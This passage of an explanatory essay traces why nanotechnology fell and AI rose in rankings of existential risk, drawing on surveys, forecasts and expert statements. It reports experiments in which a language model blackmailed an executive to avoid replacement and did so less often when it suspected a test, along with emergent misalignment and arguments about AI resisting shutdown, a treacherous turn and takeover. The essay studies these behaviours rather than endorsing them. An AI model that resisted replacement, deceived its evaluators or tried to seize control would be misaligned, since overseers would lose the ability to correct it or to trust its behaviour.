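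The most careful of the three assessments was a study requested by the US Congress on whether molecular self-assembly could be used for manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules move around and settle into a stable pattern without being placed. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that this was feasible for materials and moderately complex devices. In more complex devices, errors become a problem because each added part is another chance for one, and simple self-assembly cannot correct them. If one atom in a million is misplaced, a replicator of a billion atoms has about a thousand faults.

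The committee also examined Drexler's proposed factories, which would need very few errors, very high speed and almost no wasted energy to make large objects cheaply. It did not identify a mistake in Drexler's calculations, but it found that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas, and decided that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies the factories might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets and to modern studies of space elevators. Rockets reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison leaves open whether the factories could be built. The committee recommended funding experiments that could be linked to the theory. Drexler's supporters publicised that advice, as in the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology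 report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

None of this refuted Drexler. In 2015 Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation, and the people it interviewed mostly found some form of the technology plausible in principle. The three verdicts also came too early to explain the fall in the rankings directly, since respondents to the 2008 survey gave their 5% estimate after all of them. But disputes like this can discourage young chemists from entering a field and agencies from funding it, so this one may have contributed to the lack of progress that followed.

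### The machines that did not arrive

Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would help to end poverty, clean up the environment and extend human life. With three years of the decade left, nobody has built an assembler. Drexler and Phoenix were more careful, telling Open Philanthropy that nanotechnology powerful enough to be dangerous might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Neither condition was met, so their forecast hasn't failed.

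Ben Snodin, who studied nanotechnology at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then at the research group Rethink Priorities, made some of the few numerical forecasts. In 2022 he guessed that the field had come perhaps 10% of the way in 35 years. Techniques for moving single atoms with a microscope tip had not improved much since IBM's 1989 demonstration, and nobody had yet used protein machinery to put molecules in chosen positions, perhaps the first step on Drexler's preferred route.

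*Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a page by the effective altruism careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives two more of Snodin's guesses: a 20–70% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible at all, and a 4–5% chance that it arrives by 2040. By "advanced" he meant roughly a factory that can make its own weight in high-performance products within three days, for no more than $1,000 a kilogram. If it is possible, he put the median arrival date at 2110. That is less pessimistic than it sounds, because at the pace of the previous 35 years, the remaining 90% of the way would take another 315 years. Snodin called his numbers "very made up", but they are good enough to show how a delay can lower a risk's ranking.

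In the three-factor breakdown, the 2008 survey's medians for nanotechnology weapons imply 25% for arrival and catastrophe together, and about 20% for the final step. Respondents didn't say how the 25% divided between arrival and catastrophe, so we assume a 50% chance of arrival and a 50% chance of catastrophe after arrival. Snodin's figures imply about a 20% chance of arrival by 2100, which is slightly less than half the midpoint of his range for feasibility. The table changes only the chance of arrival.

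| Chance of arrival | Arrival | × catastrophe | × terminal | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey, by 2100 (assumed split) | 50% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Snodin, by 2100 | 20% | 50% | 20% | 2% |
| Snodin, by 2040 | 4.5% | 50% | 20% | 0.45% |
| Snodin, by 2040, before transformative AI | 1.5% | 50% | 20% | 0.15% |

(Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.)

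In the second row, which uses Snodin's slow timetable, the risk for the century is still 2%. That would have tied with engineered pandemics in the 2008 survey and ranked above nuclear war. Dividing the 25% differently gives anything from 1% to 4%. For the risk to fall by 94%, the chance of arrival by 2100 would have to drop from 50% to 3%, which is far below Snodin's guesses. Slow progress is a good reason for nanotechnology to have slipped from first place, but it explains the near disappearance only if people had switched from considering the whole century to considering the next twenty years, or had also come to think the technology less dangerous.

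### The expectation of a warning

One reason to focus on shorter periods is that starting work early may help little. Open Philanthropy interviewed Drexler, Phoenix, the physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty, and Adam Marblestone, an MIT scientist who advised the foundation. The five thought it "extremely unlikely" that someone watching the field closely would be surprised by a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities, unless a government developed them in secret. They disagreed about how plausible a secret programme was.

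A funder can reasonably conclude from this that the problem can wait. 80,000 Hours reasons similarly, rating the problem as "sometimes recommended" and noting that low investment in the technology makes the risk less urgent and that warning signs are very likely. Both organisations were deciding where to put money and careers, not estimating how likely nanotechnology is to end humanity. Readers may easily mistake the topic's absence from their priorities for a low estimate of the risk.

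A warning also helps only if somebody is watching for it and governments then act on it, which they had failed to do before the nuclear arms race. Snodin estimated that the equivalent of about one person was working full-time on nanotechnology strategy worldwide in 2022. Open Philanthropy itself listed the amount of lead time among its unanswered questions.

The five interviewees were also a narrow group. Two had co-written the 2004 paper. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the review, disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford. Still, the sceptics and the enthusiasts agreed about the warning, although they disagreed about much else.

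### The word and the money

Drexler has his own explanation for the lack of progress. He popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s as a name for machines that build with atomic precision. By the early 2000s it covered almost any work on things smaller than 100 nanometres, including stain-resistant trousers, and he had started to say "molecular manufacturing" instead. Researchers in the newer fields did not want the public to associate them with grey goo. Drexler says their efforts to distance themselves led to "false scientific denials" of his original idea.

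Some evidence supports this. The New Atlantis, an American magazine, reported in 2004 that politicians who voted to fund nanotechnology had molecular manufacturing in mind, while an industry spokesman dismissed Drexler's ideas as fantasies. Smalley had a similar motive. Drexler's open letter quotes him as saying that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology and that the government's programme should go ahead. By 2015 that programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, had an annual budget of more than $1.5 billion. Open Philanthropy found no focused effort on atomically precise manufacturing anywhere, although the National Research Council had recommended relevant experiments nine years earlier.

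The engineer J. Storrs Hall argues in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* that materials scientists took over the name "nanotechnology", ruined the reputation of the people who had been using it, and kept the money.

Richard Jones thought progress was slow mainly because the science is hard. He acknowledged that ambitious and uncertain projects struggle to get grants, but he also argued that much ordinary laboratory work on nanoscale physics bears directly on Drexler's designs, so they have not gone untested. Snodin guessed that by 2022 fairly well-directed work was receiving between $10 million and $100 million a year, mostly for microscope methods that he thought less promising. Jones had estimated that significantly enlarging the field would cost about $150 million over ten years, so if Snodin's guess is right, a lack of funds is a weaker explanation for slow progress in the 2020s than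 in the 2000s.

Both accounts can be partly true. If the obstacle was a lack of money, one determined government or billionaire could revive the risk within a few years, but probably not if the obstacle was chemistry.

The change in the word's meaning may also have affected the rankings. Someone who looked up the dangers of nanotechnology in 2000 would have found Bill Joy's warning about grey goo. Ten years later, they would have found a lot about whether tiny particles in sunscreen are toxic. Open Philanthropy heard that academics working on the ethics of nanotechnology also mostly studied new materials, so few new people were learning about the older worry.

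### The move to AI

In an online discussion in the early 2020s, someone who had followed Drexler's ideas for years asked why effective altruists worried about AI but not assemblers. He found the arguments about both quite logical. He thought that if the movement had existed in the 1990s, grey goo and nanotechnology war would have been high on its list.

Another participant guessed that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had made AI feel near and real, while nothing similar had happened in nanotechnology. His other guess was a founder effect, in which some leaders of the movement believed that AI would come first and the larger community took its interests from them. He doubted that most members had worked out for themselves how far off each technology was.

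Deep learning can't have started the decline. The compiler of the 2020 database dated the drop in discussion to around 2010, and deep learning's first famous success, in a contest to recognise objects in photographs, came in 2012. It could well have kept people from returning to nanotechnology, but it could explain only the fall in rank, since progress in AI is not in itself a reason to think nanotechnology less dangerous. The founder effect fits the dates better, because effective altruism was taking shape around 2010, when Yudkowsky and others had already turned from nanotechnology to AI, but this explanation is still only an insider's guess. And if the founders had good reasons to expect AI to arrive first, their followers were relying on the founders' judgment about technology rather than following a fashion.

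The same participant also gave a reason that concerns the danger itself, which is that no one has a motive to build grey goo apart from the rare person who wants to kill everybody. An advanced AI, by contrast, could pursue harmful goals that nobody intended it to have. This difference is real, but the argument applies less well to the arms race, in which ordinary governments with ordinary motives build the weapons.

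Nanotechnology stayed in the discussion as something a superintelligence might build. In 2022 Yudkowsky described how a hostile AI might kill everyone. In his scenario, the AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and persuades somebody to mix what arrives in the post. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds airborne replicators that spread around the world and strike at the same moment. Much of this, including the replicators, comes from the older nanotechnology scenarios. But an AI now does the designing, so Yudkowsky's old dispute with Billy Brown about how fast human engineers could design an assembler matters much less.

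A forecaster who thinks this way will count the deaths under AI. Snodin's figures suggest how much that could matter. He broke down his estimate for nanotechnology that arrives by 2040 but after transformative AI:

*16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (nanotechnology is feasible) × 40% (it then arrives by 2040) ≈ 3%*

His total of 4–5% includes the 1–2% chance that nanotechnology comes first, and the rest, about two thirds, depends on AI. If forecasters assign that share to AI, the entry for nanotechnology falls by two thirds even though nobody has become less worried about nanotechnology. Assigning the share to nanotechnology could also mislead, because an AI that wanted to kill everyone might have other means, such as engineered pathogens. Taking nanotechnology out of the scenario would therefore not lower the estimate for AI by much.

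### Recent laboratory work

Experiments have picked up since Snodin made his estimates. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports building carbon structures on a silicon surface by positioning molecules to bond at chosen sites. This is "mechanosynthesis", the kind of chemistry that Smalley and Drexler argued about. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) covers two basic operations, adding and removing atoms. At least one reaction therefore belongs on Smalley's list of reliable ones. Blue and Morin's co-authors include Robert Freitas, who calculated the speed of grey goo in 2000, and Ralph Merkle, another of Drexler's early allies.

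AI has begun to do some of the work of positioning molecules. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that moves individual molecules into place. *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (Adrien, 2026) reports that in one experiment the system worked for more than 25 hours to make a single structure with electronic properties the researchers had chosen in advance. Drexler's designs, by contrast, call for enormous numbers of devices working at once, each performing more than a million operations a second.

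The *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) sets out what would have to happen in between. Researchers would first demonstrate mechanosynthesis with large instruments, then build microscopic assemblers, then smaller ones, and eventually use mechanosynthesis to make huge numbers of nanoscale machines that work in parallel. The experiments of 2026 belong to the first of these stages. (Commercial names can mislead here. Atomic Machines, which has raised $250 million for what it calls a "matter compiler", makes micro-machines, as Popa (2026), in *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch*, reports, and doesn't place individual atoms.)

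Progress with proteins has been much faster. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, and researchers now use AI to design proteins that don't exist in nature. Drexler had wanted to begin with designed proteins since the 1980s, so an important obstacle at the start of his route has shrunk, but the later ones remain. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that a protein-based machine would be too floppy to place small molecules accurately, because heat makes it jiggle, and that it would be used to help build stiffer machines. Jones could not rule out that transition, but found it completely unclear how anyone would manage it. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026), an otherwise enthusiastic survey of the field, still calls the molecular factory a long-term goal.

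AI might also shorten the later stages by doing the research. Snodin's 16% for transformative AI by 2040 dates from before ChatGPT, and many people would now choose a higher number. At 60%, the same multiplication gives a 12% chance that nanotechnology arrives by 2040 as a result of AI, four times his figure. 80,000 Hours mentions this possibility but doubts that work done now would still be relevant afterwards, because automated research would already have changed the world. On that view, nanotechnology could become more dangerous than it was in 2022 without regaining its old place on the lists.

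## How AI moved from one entry among several to first place

AI and nanotechnology weapons tied for first place in the 2008 Oxford survey, and AI ranked first alone once nanotechnology dropped off the lists. Respondents also rated AI well above nuclear war, although computers at the time could not hold a conversation or reliably tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog. The respondents were relying on an argument about machines that nobody knew how to build, and most of the evidence about real systems came after AI had reached first place.

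### The argument before 2012

Worries that machines might displace people go back at least to the writer Samuel Butler in 1863. The modern argument begins about a century later with the British statistician I. J. Good. He pointed out that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge drew heavily on Good's idea and thought it might lead to the "physical extinction of the human race". Ray Kurzweil predicted a similar event for 2045 but was much more confident that people could control it.

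An intelligence explosion would be dangerous only if the machines did something people didn't want. In 2002 Bostrom explained how the builders of the first superintelligence could cause this by giving it the wrong goals by mistake. In his example, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

A machine that intelligent could do this even though it would surely know that nobody wanted it, because understanding what people want is different from wanting it too. A successful con man, for example, understands what his victims want without wanting it for them. Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

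In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that very different goals can lead to similar behaviour. Whatever its goal, a machine will usually achieve it better if it has more money, computers and energy, and if nobody switches it off or changes the goal. A machine with a harmless-sounding task could therefore have a reason to resist its owners. If it were also much more capable than they were, they might never be able to correct a mistake in the goal they gave it.

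The argument assumes that the machine pursues goals in the world over long periods, as a person does, and that it becomes overwhelmingly powerful before anyone notices and repairs the fault. Someone could agree that goals are hard to specify and still reject either assumption, and before 2012 nobody could test them.

The dangers of nanotechnology depended much more on its users than those of AI did. An assembler has no goals, so it could kill everyone only if somebody released a replicator on purpose, started a war, or carelessly let a replicator escape. Engineers could also leave out the dangerous part, as Drexler did when he replaced free-living replicators with factories. With AI, the dangerous part is the ability to pursue a goal competently in many situations, which is also what customers would pay for. Well-meaning people at the leading laboratory could also make the fatal mistake,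 so keeping AI away from people who would misuse it would not be enough.

### *Superintelligence* and the 2015 open letter

Bostrom gave badly programmed superintelligence a single paragraph in his 2002 list of existential risks. In 2014 he published a book about it, *Superintelligence*, which added a reason to distrust tests. He argued that a machine with bad goals and a good understanding of its situation would behave well while people could still correct it, then stop behaving well once they couldn't, which he called the "treacherous turn". If he was right, years of good behaviour would be only weak evidence of safety, and sceptics couldn't refute the argument by pointing to machines that behave well.

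The book brought the argument to people outside the small circle that had discussed it since the 1990s, though it contained no measurements that could show how likely the danger was. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

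The letter did not mention extinction. An accompanying document on research priorities covered unemployment, legal liability for driverless cars, and the control of very capable machines. A signature therefore shows only that the signer thought these subjects deserved research. LeCun signed the letter and later became a prominent critic of the idea that AI might wipe out humanity.

Concern about extinction from AI had only recently gained even limited respectability among AI researchers. Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that he had entered the field hoping the experts had good reasons not to worry about extinction, but found that hardly anyone was thinking about it. He said the topic was taboo for most of his time in the field, and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers. If he is right, AI researchers'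 earlier silence doesn't show that they had examined the argument and rejected it.

### Deep learning and the surveys of AI researchers

Krueger had become worried in 2012, when he took Hinton's online course on deep learning and realised that it might produce superintelligence within a few decades. In deep learning, programmers set up a network with a huge number of adjustable values, and a training process changes the values to improve the network's performance. The programmers don't write the rules that the system follows. Progress no longer depended on somebody working out how thinking works, because performance kept improving with larger networks, more data and more computing power.

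Deep learning also changed the argument about goals. Bostrom had imagined people writing the wrong instruction for an AI. Training instead rewards good performance, and the network acquires whatever tendencies happen to produce it. Its designers can't simply inspect the network to check what those tendencies are.

Surveys don't show AI researchers bringing their forecasts forward soon after 2012. Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups of AI experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median answer gave even odds of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences in 2016, the date was 2061. The earlier survey had included people attending meetings on the theory and future of general AI, who had more reason than most to think it achievable.

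Grace and colleagues repeated their survey in 2022 and again in 2023, when they added conferences and a journal. They defined human-level AI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Year | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds of human-level AI by | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
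| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |

The date by which AI researchers expected human-level AI hardly changed during six years of rapid progress. It then moved 13 years earlier in about one year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. But their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was still 5% in 2023. Respondents gave this estimate assuming that human-level AI would exist at some point, so their answers didn't depend on when they expected it.

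Neither number is very reliable. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 when machines would be able to do every human *occupation*, instead of every task, respondents gave even odds of this happening by 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, yet the answers are 69 years apart, about five times the shift in the forecast between 2022 and 2023.

The median also doesn't show that a large minority were much more worried. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers answered a direct question about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median was again 5%, but their mean was 16.2%. It also reports an average of 50.5% on a similar question among people who attended a talk on the subject at Harvard, and attributes the difference partly to the audience having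 chosen to be there.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives newer forecasts of the date, collected in April and May 2026 from a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly an affordable system that outperforms nearly all professionals at almost all non-physical work. If that happens, the median expert gave a 50% chance of it happening by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts reached even odds between those years. That is close to the 2016 answer of 2061, although the panel was considering an easier achievement.

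The panel may be too cautious. In an earlier round, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model scored 33% on one batch soon after the survey closed, as the institute acknowledged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The panellists have also raised their expectations slightly. In 2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters the same question: how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

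An earlier expected date for human-level AI can raise the estimated risk over a decade far more than the risk over a century. In 2016, the researchers already gave it better than even odds of arriving by 2100. If they had become certain it would arrive by then and changed nothing else, their estimate of the risk by 2100 would at most have doubled. The same change in dates could multiply the estimated risk over a decade many times. An early arrival might also make the technology more dangerous, because people would have less time to learn how to control it.

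### The 2023 statement and Ord's second look

In May 2023 Hinton left Google and began to warn publicly about the technology he had helped to create, and Bengio expressed similar fears. At the end of the month the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

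Unlike the 2015 letter, the statement used the word "extinction". It didn't give a probability or rank AI above the other two dangers. It mattered because of who had signed it, which made it hard to dismiss the fear as a misunderstanding by people who didn't know how AI worked. Some critics suspected the companies of exaggerating their products' power or hoping for rules that would hold back smaller competitors. That suspicion applies less to Hinton, who said he had left his job so he could speak freely.

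Ord described the months around the statement as an amazing shift in what politicians and AI leaders were willing to discuss. By the end of 2023, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and Britain and the United States had announced national institutes for AI safety. But when Ord revisited his estimate in February 2024, he called the changes in AI risk "mixed" and did not raise his estimate.

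One reason was that the technology had changed direction. When Ord wrote his book, the leading systems were agents that learned to win games, and it was hard to see how anyone could teach them human values. The language models that followed were trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including most of what people have said about right and wrong. Ord thought the problem had shifted from giving AI enough information about ethics to making it care. Language models were also not inherently agents, so the older scenarios did not directly apply to them. Because they learned from human text, he thought their abilities might level off near those of the best humans unless developers found a new approach.

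Ord weighed this against the growing race between companies. Microsoft had rushed out a chatbot that threatened some users, and Google had merged its two AI laboratories and begun quickly adding language models to its products. He feared that this pressure would make it harder for laboratories to stop if a system became too dangerous. He saw the new interest from governments as an improvement.

Ord's original reasoning also helps explain why he kept the figure of 1 in 10. In the book, he started from roughly even odds that AI would outperform humans at almost every task within a century. Together with the 1 in 10 figure, that implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. Certainty that it was coming would therefore have raised his estimate only to 1 in 5, and he rounded so coarsely that a doubling might not have changed the published figure.

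One of his reassuring points has weakened since, because companies now sell language models as agents that work for hours on their own.

### Misaligned behaviour in tests

By 2025 researchers could test parts of the old argument with experiments. In one, described in BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen*, Owain Evans and colleagues gave a language model extra training on a narrow task. In the best-known version, the task was to write code with security holes without warning the user. The model then began to praise dictators and give malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code, which Evans calls "emergent misalignment". The effect disappeared when users in the training examples said they wanted the insecure code for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone was not the cause.

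The experiment supports Ord's point that making AI care is the harder problem. A small amount of training changed the model's behavior, even though its training data included just as much writing about ethics as before.

Also in 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies as email assistants in fictional firms. In one test, the assistant learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, though nobody had told it to protect itself. Omohundro had predicted this kind of behaviour 17 years earlier. But Anthropic had arranged the situation so that the model had few other ways to achieve its goal, and the model may have been imitating the many stories about rogue machines in its training text.

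In a follow-up, Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good test results are less reassuring, much as Bostrom had warned.

These experiments provide evidence that training can produce harmful goals nobody intended and that a model may resist replacement, but little evidence that such a model could overpower humanity. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible" in a report reviewed by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Whether the rating stays low depends largely on how quickly the models become more capable.

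### AI that speeds up AI research

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The team looked at internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main estimate in its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

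METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. If that share applies to the extra speed, research without AI's help would have gone about 1.2 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

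The estimate matters so much because the acceleration might compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A simplified calculation shows how a modest speed-up can lead to such a conclusion. Suppose that each year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace, multiplies the speed of research by a factor *s*. The next year's worth then takes 1/*s* years, the one after that 1/*s*² years, and so on:

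*total time = 1/s + 1/s² + 1/s³ + … = 1/(s − 1) years*

If *s* is 2, the steps take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, for a total of one year. No real process can speed up forever, so the result is only a rough date for when progress would become too fast to follow. If *s* is 1.4, the total is two and a half years, and if it is 1.1, the total is ten. METR's range therefore covers anything from about six months to a decade, even if the acceleration compounds at a constant rate. If each improvement helps less than the one before, there may be no such date. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but it could measure only the current speed of research.

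Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the idea of AI systems building better AI systems was abstract and futuristic "until recently", and argues that people still lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion is possible, when it might happen and what risks it poses.

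METR's work mostly concerns when very capable AI might arrive, but it has also assessed the danger from existing systems. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low, although it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

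### Paul Christiano's warning

A few days after METR's report, Paul Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto. Christiano had helped invent the standard method of training language models from human feedback, had led AI safety work for the US government, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

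Many people could survive such a takeover, though he thought it reasonably likely that many would die. The takeover would still be an existential catastrophe if humanity never regained control. His figures are therefore comparable with Ord's, which cover permanent ruin, but not with the tournament's estimates of extinction.

Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026), and the chance within three years near 50% if the laboratories take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*, 2026). In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he gave a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slowed down. Dividing 10% by 1 in 3 suggests that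 he expected such a system to take over about 30% of the time, but this is only a rough guide because the estimates assume different things about what the laboratories do. He also thought that no single existing method had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

Christiano had changed his mind. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In a 2023 blog post, summarised by Longterm Wiki, he put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22%. That estimate had no three-year limit, so expecting powerful AI sooner could not by itself have raised it to 50%. He must either have come to think a takeover is more likely once powerful AI exists, or have given a higher figure because the new estimate is conditional on laboratories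 doing nothing to prevent one.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects high estimates from other researchers who have worked at the leading companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, estimated the chance of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These people know the technology unusually well, and some have seen evidence that the public has not. But journalists are more likely to report alarming numbers, so a collection of these statements can't replace a survey.

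### The case for slower change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that slower change in people and organisations will limit the pace of its effects. Discovering a drug faster doesn't bring it to patients sooner if clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and Narayanan had made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

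They also doubt that existing measurements show how close AI is to doing AI research on its own. Most tests use tasks whose answers are easy to check. AI has improved rapidly on these, but they see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended work. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is a good objection to extrapolating from METR's figures, since much of METR's evidence also came from tasks with clear answers. It is less clear how long it will hold, and the three plan to repeat their tests on newer models.

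The argument about slow institutions is weaker against a takeover than against predictions of rapid economic growth. A drug company has to wait for regulators to approve its product, but a hostile AI would not wait for approval. It would still need electricity, computers and some way to act in the physical world, and people could make those harder to capture. That is part of why Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient instead of relying only on models to behave safely. If they are right, a faulty AI is less likely to cause a permanent catastrophe than Christiano thinks, even if the technology arrives when he expects.

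The researcher Ege Erdil disagrees mostly about timing. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* cites him as an example of someone who expects AI to take decades to match humans but doesn't necessarily expect slower progress on benchmarks. He thinks benchmarks are a poorer guide to real ability than many forecasters assume. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted 2025 benchmark results about equally well, so those results can't show which group is right about the date.

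The gap between him and Christiano matters a great deal for deciding what to do in the next three years, but much less for ranking risks up to 2100, because AI that takes a few decades to match humans could still arrive well before then.

### Whether public alarm put AI first

Public worry after ChatGPT is unlikely to explain AI's move to first place, because AI was already ranked first before ChatGPT came out. Ord finished his book in 2019 and published it in 2020 with AI at the top. Both groups in the forecasting tournament ranked AI first in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The statement on extinction followed in May 2023. The clearest evidence of wide public worry came later still. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll from September 2026, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)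 reports another, in which respondents complained about the pace of AI.

When public alarm about AI rose in 2023, Ord did not raise his estimate. He thought the new attention had lowered the risk somewhat by improving the chances of regulation. The rankings may have contributed to the alarm, since people who had ranked AI first for years were among those warning politicians and the public.

Despite this timing, deep learning could have contributed to AI's rise. By 2019 Ord had seen AI beat the best human players at Go and other difficult games, and he had those systems in mind when he wrote. In 2014, before most of these successes, his colleague Sandberg had ranked AI third, behind nuclear war and engineered pandemics. But AI had also shared first place in 2008, so it could rank that high without these advances.

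### How much of the rise came from other risks falling

On Bostrom's 2002 list, nanotechnology misuse, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulated world all ranked above AI. Concern about nanotechnology then declined, and later lists mostly left out the simulation. Those changes alone would have put AI second, behind nuclear war.

AI already ranked above nuclear war in the 2008 survey, where the median estimate of extinction risk was five times as high for AI. In the 2022 tournament, the ratio was about five to one among both superforecasters and specialists. AI's lead over nuclear war barely changed during the 14 years in which deep learning transformed the field. AI's higher ranking in 2008 must have come from the argument for AI risk or from the kind of person who attended in Oxford.

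The estimate for AI fell in that period, from 5% in 2008 to about 3% in both the tournament specialists' forecasts and the 2023 recalculation. Nanotechnology weapons would have ranked above AI in both later exercises if they had kept their 5% from 2008. Ord's 10% is higher, but it also covers takeovers that people survive.

The clearest increases in estimates of existential risk from AI came in 2026, from individuals such as Christiano. These increases may prove well founded, but they do not explain how AI reached first place, because it had done so at least six years earlier.

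## Pandemic risk before and after COVID-19

Most lists since 2008 have ranked engineered pandemics, caused by pathogens that people deliberately made or modified, between second and fourth. Natural pandemics rank far lower. COVID-19 may have killed more than 25 million people, yet the order hardly changed, because a disease can kill that many without coming close to killing everyone.

### The limit on natural pandemics

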